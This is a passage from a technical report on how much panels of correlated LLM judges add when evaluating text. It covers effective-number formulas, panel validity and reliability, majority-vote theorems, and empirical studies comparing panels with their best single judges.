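Simpler checks are still worth running before paying for readers. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used five judges to score two small models that coach dental hygiene students. They looked for missing or constant scores, tested whether each judge favoured its own model family, and checked whether the choice of coach depended on the judge. They found no favouritism, but they did find responses that had been cut short and one judge's warnings of made-up content, which no other judge supported.

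A warning from only one judge may be correct, since the other four may all miss the same problem. DeShong and colleagues say that judges who agree may share a bias, and that only independent expert grading can show whether their scores are accurate. They have not yet done this grading.

### The case for trusting agreement

Agreement still has some value, because judges can agree by recognising the same strengths in a text. That seems to explain most of their agreement on task quality in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, where about 70 per cent of what the judges had in common was also common to the readers.

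Low judge-human correlations can also make judges look worse than they are. On linguistic acceptability, even a judge that perfectly reproduced what the readers had in common would correlate at only √0.357 = 0.60 with a single reader. Reporting the observed correlation of 0.207 without that ceiling exaggerates the judge's failure. Mukherjee and colleagues accept that noisy labels, ambiguous answers and unfamiliar material could contribute to the gap between their criteria. Better judges may also narrow the gap, as the stronger models did on overall usefulness in LitReview Arena.

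The more correlated two judges' errors are, the less their agreement should raise confidence. Suppose two judges each pick the better of two stories 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they will be right on 84 per cent of the pairs where they agree. With an error correlation of 0.4, that falls to 77 per cent. If they always make the same mistakes, the second judge adds no information and the figure stays at 70 per cent.

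## Calculating what a panel of correlated judges is worth

An evaluator can calculate how much each extra judge will add before paying for it. One formula uses the error correlation to calculate the effective number of judges, and another uses the raw inter-judge correlation to calculate the panel's gain in validity. The formulas look alike, but using the wrong correlation in either gives a wrong answer.

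### The effective number of judges

Suppose k judges score the same stories and we average their scores. Each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors correlate at ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Here there are k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) ordered pairs with a covariance of ρσ² each. Dividing by k² turns the sum into an average:

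variance of the average error = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²]/k² = σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k.

If n judges made unrelated errors, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of judges = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ, and no panel with that error correlation can exceed it.

| Error correlation ρ | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
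| 0.2 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 5.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 2.14 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.8 are worth 1.19 independent judges, and adding more judges at that correlation can't raise the figure above 1.25. If each judge is typically wrong by 1.5 points, the average of the five is typically wrong by 1.37, compared with 0.67 if their errors were unrelated. Finding judges whose errors are less correlated can help more than adding any number of similar ones. For example, three judges at 0.4 are worth as much as an unlimited number at 0.6.

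The formula comes from survey research. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to LLM judges and credits it to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so a pollster learns less from interviewing twenty people on one street than from interviewing twenty people across the country. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) works out the equivalent for experts whose estimates have correlated errors, and describes the resulting upper limits as "remarkably low".

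A single ρ can hide the difference between lasting bias and chance variation. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) describes twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 but whose chance variation is unrelated. Averaging their scores cuts the chance variation to 0.29 of one evaluator's, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. If the panel scored the stories again, its scores would therefore change very little, even though they would be nearly as biased as a single member's.

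Repeated guesses by one person have the same weakness as repeated runs of one judge. Arbuzov cites an experiment with 428 participants in which the average of two guesses by one person was as accurate as the average of guesses from 1.11 different people. With three weeks between the guesses, the figure rose to 1.32.

### What a panel adds to validity

The effective number describes how much error averaging removes, but evaluators usually want to know how closely the panel will track the readers. To find out, rescale each judge's scores to have a standard deviation of 1. Let v be the judges' average validity and r the average correlation between two judges' scores. The panel's average score has a covariance of v with the readers' standardised scores, just as a typical judge's does. Its standard deviation, however, shrinks to √((1 + (k − 1)r)/k), because some of the judges' differences cancel.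 A correlation is a covariance divided by the standard deviations, so

panel validity = v × √(k/(1 + (k − 1)r)).

Robin Hogarth published this result in 1978, in a paper on combining experts' opinions. The result doesn't require the judges to be equally good or equally similar to one another, since it uses only the two averages.

The multiplier depends only on k and r, so an evaluator can calculate it from the judges' scores without an answer key. Estimating the starting level, v, still requires human ratings. In both panels from the previous section, the judges' scores correlate at 0.70, mostly because of shared bias in one panel and mostly because of quality in the other. Five judges therefore give both panels a multiplier of √(5/3.8) = 1.15, which raises validity from 0.45 to 0.51 in the biased panel and from 0.71 to 0.81 in the other. With unlimited judges, the two panels would reach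 0.53 and 0.85.

Most of the gain comes from the first few added judges. At r = 0.70, the second judge raises validity by 8.5 per cent, the fifth by 1.0 per cent and the ninth by 0.3 per cent.

The square of the multiplier has the same form as the effective number, and Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, call the two results "essentially, equivalent". However, Clemen and Winkler's model uses the correlation between experts' errors, while Hogarth's formula uses the correlation between their opinions. In the two example panels, the error correlations are 0.625 and 0.40, so five judges have effective numbers of 1.43 and 1.92. An evaluator who used the raw correlation of 0.70 would get 1.32 for both panels.

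*RoPoLL* (2026), which proposes a way of combining judges' scores, uses 1/ρ to calculate limits of 2.0 and 1.4 effective judges from average inter-judge correlations of 0.49 and 0.71. It attributes the higher correlation to judges converging on similar scores, which suggests that these are raw correlations. If so, adding judges could raise squared validity by a factor of at most 2.0 or 1.4. The limits don't show how many independent judges the panels contain, because judges may agree partly because they are recognizing the same differences in quality.

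Hogarth's formula also explains why a weaker judge can be the better addition. Suppose two judges each have a validity of 0.60 and correlate at 0.80, so their average has a validity of 0.63. There are three candidates for the third place:

| Third judge's validity | Correlation with the other two | Panel validity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

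The second candidate is less accurate than the first but adds far more to the panel. The third is just as different but so inaccurate that the panel would do better without it.

Human experts' judgments can also be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu list average correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. At a correlation of 0.90, even an unlimited number of experts would raise validity by only 5 per cent over a single expert.

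Their explanation is that experts rely on the same cues, and that the cues are correlated. In their experiment, baseball enthusiasts valued players from a few statistics. The enthusiasts' valuations correlated at 0.88 when the statistics correlated at 0.74, and at 0.61 when the statistics correlated at 0.27. Similarly, if stories with good prose also tend to have good plots, a judge that gives most weight to prose and one that gives most weight to plot could still give similar scores.

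### The ceiling with unlimited judges and readers

Human ratings are noisy too, and averaging more readers raises the panel's measured validity by the same mechanism. Let JJ, HH and JH stand for the judge-judge, human-human and judge-human correlations in the agreement triple. The average of k judges should correlate with the average of m readers at

JH / √([JJ + (1 − JJ)/k] × [HH + (1 − HH)/m]).

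As k and m grow, the terms divided by k and m disappear, which leaves

ceiling = JH/√(JJ × HH).

This is the correlation between what the judges have in common and what the readers have in common. Adding more judges of the same kind can't raise this correlation.

The table applies these formulas to the triples that Mukherjee and colleagues published for answers in eight Indian languages. The figures are this report's own calculations, and each is a correlation with the average of an unlimited number of readers. The calculations assume that the judges are interchangeable with one another, and that the readers are too.

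| Criterion | One reader | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality (checkable) | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Hallucinations | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

On task quality, two judges would already be better than one reader.

We can check the formula against correlations that Mukherjee and colleagues measured. For the average of five judges against the average of two readers, it predicts correlations of 0.62 on task quality (0.63 measured), 0.42 on hallucinations (0.41 measured) and 0.36 on linguistic acceptability (0.38 measured). Going from five judges to an unlimited number is still an extrapolation, and it assumes that new judges would resemble the current five.

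With few readers, even a perfect judge can be expected to correlate with the readers' average at no more than √R, where R is the reliability of that average. Narayanan calculated this limit for the SummEval news summaries. The three experts' average had a reliability of 0.71 on relevance, so the limit was 0.845.

Group size can distort comparisons of these limits. On coherence, the limit was 0.911 for the five crowd workers and 0.890 for the three experts, which makes the crowd workers look steadier. With three crowd workers instead of five, their limit falls to 0.863, below the experts' limit.

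### Reliability of 0.95 from 1.19 judges

The Spearman–Brown formula seems to contradict the table of effective numbers. For five judges correlated at 0.8, the formula gives a high reliability of (5 × 0.8)/(1 + 4 × 0.8) = 0.95, but the table gives an effective number of only 1.19.

In the Spearman–Brown formula, 0.8 is the correlation between the judges' scores, and everything the judges share counts as signal, including any shared bias. A reliability of 0.95 means that a second panel of five similar judges would produce scores that correlate at 0.95 with the first panel's. The effective number instead uses 0.8 as the correlation between the judges' errors, so shared errors lower it.

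If five judges' scores correlate at 0.8 with one another, their average has a reliability of 0.95, whether the judges share a sense of quality or a bias. If the scores correlate only because they all track quality, the judges' errors are unrelated and the panel is worth five judges. Averaging then raises validity from 0.89 for one judge to 0.98 for the panel. If the scores correlate only because of a shared bias, validity is zero for each judge and for the panel.

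Rearranging Hogarth's formula shows how reliability and validity fit together:

panel validity = (v/√r) × √(panel reliability).

The first factor is the validity that unlimited judges would reach, and the second is the fraction of that limit the panel reaches. Both example panels have five judges who correlate at 0.70, which gives a reliability of 0.92. Both therefore reach 96 per cent of their limits, but one limit is 0.53 and the other is 0.85. High reliability means that adding more judges of the same kind would help little, whether the panel's validity is high or low.

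Several projects use the Spearman–Brown formula for LLM panels. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models without labelled data, applies it to the average inter-judge correlation. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) projects the reliability of five judges from different providers and calls the result an upper-bound estimate. Its average correlation includes only pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it leaves out agreement among the other judges.

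Reliability also depends on how much the texts vary in quality. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed short science answers with a known answer key and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark each one against a ten-item checklist. Zhu then calculated a reliability coefficient that works like the Spearman–Brown formula, with checklist items in place of judges. The coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct marks, so it did not reflect the judge's mistakes. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7 per cent, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

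The correlation r between judges also depends on how much the stories vary in quality, so an evaluator who measures r on a mixture of good and bad stories shouldn't use it to predict what a panel will add when all the stories are good.

### When some judges are more alike than others

Judges from the same family often make more similar errors than judges from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data, measured error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The effective number still applies if the judges' errors are about equally large, because the variance of a plain average then depends only on the average correlation. That average was 0.36 in *SynthAVE*, so its 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

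Kohli also uses an eigenvalue version, in which the effective number of judges is k/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of error correlations between judges. λ measures the strength of the main error pattern that the judges share. The panel is worth k judges if their errors are uncorrelated (λ = 1) and one judge if their errors are identical (λ = k). When every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, λ equals 1 + (k − 1)ρ and the two versions agree. For Kohli's nine judges, they gave 2.16 and 2.18.

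The average-correlation and eigenvalue formulas can differ when the judges form groups. Suppose four judges' errors correlate at 0.9 with one another, and a fifth judge's errors are uncorrelated with theirs. The average correlation over the ten pairs is 0.54, which gives an effective number of 1.58. The largest eigenvalue is 3.7, which gives 1.35. The correct figure for the plain average of the five scores is 1.58. The eigenvalue figure is lower because it reflects only the errors that the four similar judges share, not how much the fifth judge offsets them.

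The evaluator can raise the effective number from 1.58 to 2.08 by averaging the four similar judges' scores first, then averaging that result with the fifth judge's score. The eigenvalue version is never higher than the version based on the average correlation, and a large gap between them is a sign that the panel contains groups like these.

### Majority votes

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is the usual justification for pooling judges' votes on which of two stories is better. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) states it for an odd number of independent jurors who each have the same probability, above one half, of voting correctly. The probability that the majority is correct then rises towards 1 as jurors are added. For stories, a judge is right when it chooses the text that the readers preferred. If independent judges are each right 70 per cent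 of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time with three judges, 84 per cent with five and 90 per cent with nine.

Correlation usually reduces these gains, but the average error correlation isn't enough to calculate by how much. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example of three judges who beat an independent panel despite strongly correlated errors (panel A in the table). Panel B, added here for comparison, has the same individual accuracy and correlation.

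| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges right | 50% of pairs | 60% of pairs |
| Two right | 30% | 0% |
| One right | 0% | 30% |
| None right | 20% | 10% |
| Accuracy of each judge | 70% | 70% |
| Error correlation | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 80% | 60% |

When the judges split two to one, the two are always right in panel A and always wrong in panel B, so panel B's majority does worse than a single judge. An evaluator who knew only the 70 per cent and the 0.52 couldn't tell which panel they had.

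Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes in 1992. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), a review of this literature, he found conditions under which a majority still beats the average voter, and showed that negative correlation between groups can raise its accuracy. He also proved a minimum for the majority's accuracy that requires only the average accuracy and the pairwise correlations. For judges with equal accuracy p and an effective number n, it simplifies to

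majority accuracy ≥ (p − ½)²/[(p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/n].

The guarantee is often too weak to be useful. For nine independent judges with 70 per cent accuracy, it is 63 per cent, although the majority is actually right 90 per cent of the time. With an error correlation of 0.4, the guarantee falls to 29 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin. Arrhenius and Markström explain that the guarantee has to hold for every pattern of votes consistent with the pairwise correlations, including very unfavourable ones.

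A more useful estimate requires an assumption about how the errors cluster. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* uses a beta-binomial model, in which each pair of texts has its own probability that a judge will get it right. These probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. When ρ is high, the judges are nearly all right or nearly all wrong on most pairs. The table gives the majority's accuracy under this model when each judge is right 70 per cent of the time.

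| Error correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 76% | 78% | 82% |
| 0.4 | 72% | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

An unlimited panel is right only on the pairs where a single judge is more likely than not to be right, and it gets all of those right. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) proves that in this model the unlimited majority always beats a single voter, though at 0.8 the advantage here is only 0.3 percentage points. In a different model by Kaniovski (2008), adding members to a positively correlated jury can lower its accuracy until the jury reaches a certain size, after which more members raise it.

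*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that a large group of correlated voters will still converge on the right answer under a suitable voting rule if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. This condition is plausible for a large electorate where each voter shares information with only a few others. It is much less plausible for LLM judges if each new judge is about as correlated with the existing judges as they are with each other.

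Sasahara and colleagues simulated how often a panel of fourteen advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time, would all be wrong on the same question. If the advisers were independent, this would happen about once in 20 million questions. When the simulated scores behind their votes correlated at 0.2, it happened about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5 about once in 66.

They also propose estimating a panel's effective size from how often it splits with at least two votes on each side. For the fourteen advisers, this gives 9.4 at a correlation of 0.2 and 6.6 at 0.5. Converting those correlations into error correlations between votes and using Kish's formula gives only about 5.5 and 2.7. The two methods measure different things, so an effective size based on split votes shouldn't be used in the formulas for averaged scores.

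### Picking the top model

The model in first place on a leaderboard is also likely to be one that the judges overrated. Arbuzov calculates that with 20 equally good models, the winner's score is too high by an average of 1.87 times the standard deviation of the panel's error, because 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution.

In Arbuzov's example, each judge has a consistent bias for or against each model, plus random variation twice as large as that bias. The last column assumes every model's true success rate is 50 per cent.

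| Panel | Overstatement of the winner, in log-odds | Winner's apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.09 | 89% |
| Ten judges with unrelated tastes | 0.66 | 66% |
| Ten judges whose tastes correlate at 0.9 | 1.07 | 74% |
| Unlimited judges whose tastes correlate at 0.9 | 0.89 | 71% |

The error that remains with unlimited judges depends on how strong the judges' tastes are and how similar those tastes are. Judges from another family therefore lower it only if they make the panel's tastes less alike without being much more biased.

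## What panels have added in experiments

The formulas predict that a panel of similar judges will add little. To test this, researchers have compared panels to an outside judge, to their own average member and to their best member. A panel can outperform the outside judge and its average member but still do worse than its best member.

### Three small models against GPT-4

The best-known case for panels is *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). It mainly compared GPT-4 with a panel of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 and Command R, which were small, cheap models even then. On five sets of factual questions, the judges decided whether a model's answer matched a reference answer, and the panel took a majority vote. On a sixth task, the judges scored replies to difficult user prompts, and the paper ranked nine models by the panel's average scores.

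For the questions, the table gives Cohen's κ with human annotators. The last row gives Kendall's τ with the ranking from people's votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Task | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, one search | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| HotpotQA, several searches | | 0.886 | 0.871 |
| Bamboogle | | 0.898 | 0.896 |
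| Ranking nine models | 0.667 | 0.730 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all four tasks where the table has both figures, and it cost seven to eight times less to run. It also reduced favouritism. On Bamboogle, each model that served as a judge got its most inflated score from itself, and the panel diluted that bias with two judges from other companies.

The panel did less well against its own members, beating all three on three tasks and losing to one of them on the other three. The differences on the questions were at most 0.015. In the ranking, the panel put 32 of the 36 pairs of models in the right order, compared with 31 for Haiku and 30 for GPT-4.

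The result also depended on the prompt. On Natural Questions, telling GPT-4 not to overthink the task raised its κ from 0.627 to 0.725. The same prompt lowered κ to 0.509 for GPT-3.5 and to 0.699 for the panel, so GPT-4 then beat the panel. These models are all obsolete, and five of the six tasks have reference answers. The study shows that three cheap judges could replace one expensive judge in 2024, but it is weak evidence that a panel is better than its best member.

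### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli, whose *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* supplied the formula for the effective number, tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations, and in RewardBench, it picks the better of two chatbot replies. Each item in the first three datasets has labels from 100 people, and the most common label counts as correct. For each of these three, Kohli drew equal numbers of items from those on which people disagreed least, moderately and most.

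| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel's majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel matched its best judge on MNLI, but the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points on the other three datasets. Most of the panel's value came from its first few members. On MNLI, an average group of five had an effective number of 1.96, and adding the last four judges raised it by only 0.22. Removing any one of six judges made the panel slightly more accurate, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most, by 1.3 points.

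Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature to 0.5, and the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.17. But asking the judges to reason step by step raised the error correlation to 0.456, lowered the effective number to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent.

Using different companies' models didn't make the errors independent either. The two OpenAI models' errors correlated at 0.437 and the two Meta models' at 0.435, while pairs from different families averaged 0.389. That gap of about 0.05 is very uncertain because there were only two same-family pairs. The three highest correlations were all between models from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93.

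### Where the 94 per cent comes from

The average judge was right on only 67.5 per cent of the MNLI items, so a prediction of 94 per cent for nine of them may look too high. Kohli obtained it by simulation:

1. Sort the items into three groups according to how much the 100 people disagreed.
2. For each judge and each group, count how often the judge gives each label when the correct label is, say, "contradiction".
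3. For each item, draw a label for each judge at random in those proportions, without regard to what the other judges drew, and take the majority vote.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times per item and calculate how often the majority is right.

If there were only two labels, a majority vote of nine independent judges, each 67.5 per cent accurate, would be right 87 per cent of the time. The predicted accuracy is higher with three labels because the wrong votes can split, so the correct label can win with four votes against three and two.

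The simulation keeps each judge's own weaknesses and removes only the tendency to fail on the same items. The difference between 94 and 72 per cent therefore shows how much the panel lost because its judges failed on the same items, but not why they did.

### How much of the correlation is item difficulty

Judges may fail together because they share a bias or because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli attributes only 6.8 per cent of the gap on MNLI to shared difficulty when items are split into three groups, and 13.5 per cent with ten groups. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items in the same group, which kept the effect of the groups but broke any other link between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

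Both tests measure an item's difficulty by how much people disagree about it, so items in the same group may not be equally hard for a language model. As a check, we can use the beta-binomial model from the previous section, which assumes that judges err independently once an item's difficulty is fixed. Using only Kohli's average accuracy and average error correlation, it predicts the MNLI results closely.

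| | Observed | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| All nine judges right | 29.0% | 28.8% |
| All nine judges wrong | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Majority right | 72.0% | 70.9% |

So the error counts are what we would expect if differences in item difficulty explained all of the correlation. But "difficulty" here means the chance that a model of this kind gets the item wrong, so error counts can't distinguish items that are hard for people too from items that fool only models because the models share a bias.

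The judges' answers give some evidence of bias. On 26 of the 51 items that all nine got wrong, the typical wrong answer was "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5 per cent of the full set. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number of judges was only 2.67 even on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

The cause matters to an evaluator who hopes to improve the panel, though not for calculating what the existing panel is worth. Choosing different judges can reduce shared bias but can't make a hard item easy, so the 94 per cent is not a realistic target.

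Kohli also estimates that human panels have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the models. But no single group of people labelled all the items. Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the pool of 100, which treats the annotators as interchangeable and can't show whether some of them consistently err together. The comparison also favours people, because the majority label of all 100 annotators counts as correct even when all nine models disagree with it.

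### The best judge is known only afterwards

Without labels, an evaluator can't tell which judge is best, and the best judge varies by dataset. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. An evaluator who picked one of the nine judges at random for MNLI would expect 67.5 per cent accuracy, and would get 64.4 per cent at worst. The panel's 72.0 per cent is a useful gain of 4.5 points over the average judge, and using the panel avoids the risk of choosing a poor one.

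A small set of labels may not be enough to find the best judge. With 100 labelled items, the margin of error on an accuracy near 70 per cent is about nine points, which is larger than the accuracy gap between Kohli's best and worst judges on MNLI.

Kohli also tried other ways of combining the panel's votes. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes alone, lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7 per cent and raised it on AlphaNLI to 89.5. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items changed the results by at most 0.2 points. Weights designed to offset the correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1 per cent but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2. Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, and Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation.

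That conclusion is too strong, because giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and it would close 46 per cent of the gap on SNLI and 41 per cent on RewardBench. Identifying the best judge requires labels, but so does weighting by accuracy. Weighting by accuracy failed partly because it gives judges such similar weights. A judge with 84 per cent accuracy gets only 1.12 times the weight of one with 75 per cent.

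### Thirty-two newer judges

Kohli's judges are now old, and better models might share fewer errors. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 newer judges on the same three inference datasets. The models came from ten companies and included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
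| Average judge | 66.0% | 81.2% | 90.6% |
| Best single judge | 72.0% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Panel's majority vote | 68.6% | 86.5% | 93.0% |

The panel had more than three times as many judges as Kohli's, but its effective number of judges was slightly lower on every dataset, which implies error correlations of 0.43 to 0.49. The panel beat its average member each time but beat its best member only on SNLI. Grok 4.6 was the least accurate judge on MNLI and the most accurate on AlphaNLI, so results on one task were a poor guide to results on another.

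The newer models matched the human majority on MNLI no more often than Kohli's did. This suggests that many of the "errors" are defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, so Li and colleagues also stop assuming a single correct label. They compare the share of judges that chose each label with the share of the 100 people who did. By that measure, the 32 judges did as well as a random sample of 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would do only as well as 2.4 to 4.0 people. On online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 did as well as 1.5 people.

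### A panel that beat all its members

In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, the panel did better than its best single judge. Its 21 judges, seven models with three prompts each, decide whether a product description supports a stated attribute, such as a laptop stand being silver. The panel was worth only about 2.6 votes, but its majority vote was right 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 92.1 per cent for the best single judge.

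| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven models, one prompt | 7 | 93.2% |
| Three models, three prompts | 9 | 93.7% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% |

For the same number of judges, adding models helped more than adding prompts, but the average panel of three still did slightly worse than the best single judge.

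Part of the full panel's lead comes from the way the researchers made the reference labels. A program had generated each product description together with an intended label. The researchers accepted that label without further checking if the panel's majority matched it, as it did for 88.9 per cent of the products. The panel therefore counts as right on all of these, and any judge that dissented counts as wrong. An expert decided the other 1,416 cases and agreed with the panel on 786 (56 per cent).

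An audit of 400 accepted labels gives an estimate of this advantage. The auditor overturned 12 of them, all in cases where the judges had split. Scaled to the whole dataset, this means that the panel made uncounted mistakes on about 2.1 per cent of products, so its accuracy was nearer 93 per cent. The best judge's score would change too, depending on how many of those mistakes it avoided. If it was right on 40 per cent of those products, its accuracy would be 91.7 per cent and the panel's lead would shrink from 3.1 points to 1.4. The lead would disappear only if the best judge was right on about three-quarters of them, which is unlikely because most of the judges got them wrong.

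The rest of the difference between the studies depends on how much better the best judge is than the others. On MNLI, Kohli's panel gained 4.5 points over its average member, and the best judge was 4.3 points above that average. In *SynthAVE*, the panel gained 7.2 points, and the best judge was only 4.1 above the average. The effective numbers, 2.2 and 2.6, are too close to explain why the *SynthAVE* panel clearly beat its best judge while Kohli's only tied. The tasks may explain more. A product description usually makes clear whether the stand is silver, so the other models can easily outvote one model's mistake, whereas Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about.

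An evaluator who has labels should therefore score the panel's best member as well as the panel, because the effective number alone doesn't show which will score higher.

### When every judge agrees

Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1 per cent. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, since they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, while the majority was right on only 63.1 per cent of the items where at least one judge dissented.

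In *SynthAVE*, all 21 judges agreed on 4,612 products. The reported accuracy of 100 per cent on these is uninformative, because the panel's agreement was the reason for accepting the label. Better evidence comes from the audit, in which two experts each reviewed 100 unanimous cases and found nothing to correct. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 per cent, which is still clearly better than 9.1 per cent. These cases had also passed an extra check, because the unanimous verdict matched the program's intended label.

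The beta-binomial model shows what to expect in a pairwise comparison. Suppose each judge picks the readers' preferred story 70 per cent of the time.

| Panel | Unanimous on | Wrong when unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 5 judges, independent errors | 17% of pairs | 1.4% |
| 5 judges, error correlation 0.4 | 49% of pairs | 15% |
| 9 judges, error correlation 0.4 | 37% of pairs | 12% |

Correlated judges agree far more often, and their agreement is worth much less. Going from five judges to nine barely improves it.

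Unanimity can be worth even less when the judges compare stories. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by models that do and don't reason before answering. The LLM judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3 per cent), while people preferred it 55.2 per cent of the time. All five versions of the judge had the same bias. For the DeepSeek models' stories, the judge's overall preference matched people's only 30 per cent of the time.

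The bias was partly associated with surface style. The judges do not seem to have favoured the reasoning models' stories for being familiar, since those stories were less predictable to one of the judges, Llama 3.1 70B. A panel of these five judges would have been nearly unanimous, but its verdicts would have been a much better guide to which kind of model wrote each story than to which story readers preferred.

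### No effective number yet for stories or essays

The studies by Kohli, Li and colleagues, and the *SynthAVE* team all concern labels or choices between two replies. Kohli warns that the correlation may differ when judges evaluate open-ended writing. As of December 2026, no published study appears to calculate an effective number of judges for stories or essays.

The nearest published figures come from chatbot replies. *RoPoLL* had 13 open-weight models score replies from two collections, HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback. Besides the raw correlations given earlier, it reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between judges' hits and misses, where a hit is a score within a set distance of the target. At those correlations, a panel of three would be worth about 1.5 independent judges. Accuracy improved as panels grew to three judges, and a fourth made no clear difference. But the target scores in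 UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, so the figures for that collection measure error against another model's scores, not people's.

The agreement triples that Mukherjee and colleagues measured also give a rough estimate for longer answers. The implied error correlations make their five judges worth 2.4 to 2.6 independent ones. This is somewhat better than the inference results, partly because the triple removes the effect of noise in the human ratings. Akarajaradwong and colleagues studied too few Thai bar essays to give a useful figure.

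An evaluator could calculate the number for stories, but would need many texts and many readers. Kohli's estimate stabilized at about 200 to 300 items. With few readers, the human ratings are noisy, which makes judges look more alike than they are. Li and colleagues measured this effect by using fewer human labels to recalculate a measure that expresses the variety in the judges' errors as an equivalent number of people. On MNLI, the 32 judges were equivalent to 4.24 people when the reference came from 100 labels per item, and 3.35 when it came from five. On SNLI, the figure fell from 6.46 to 4.36.

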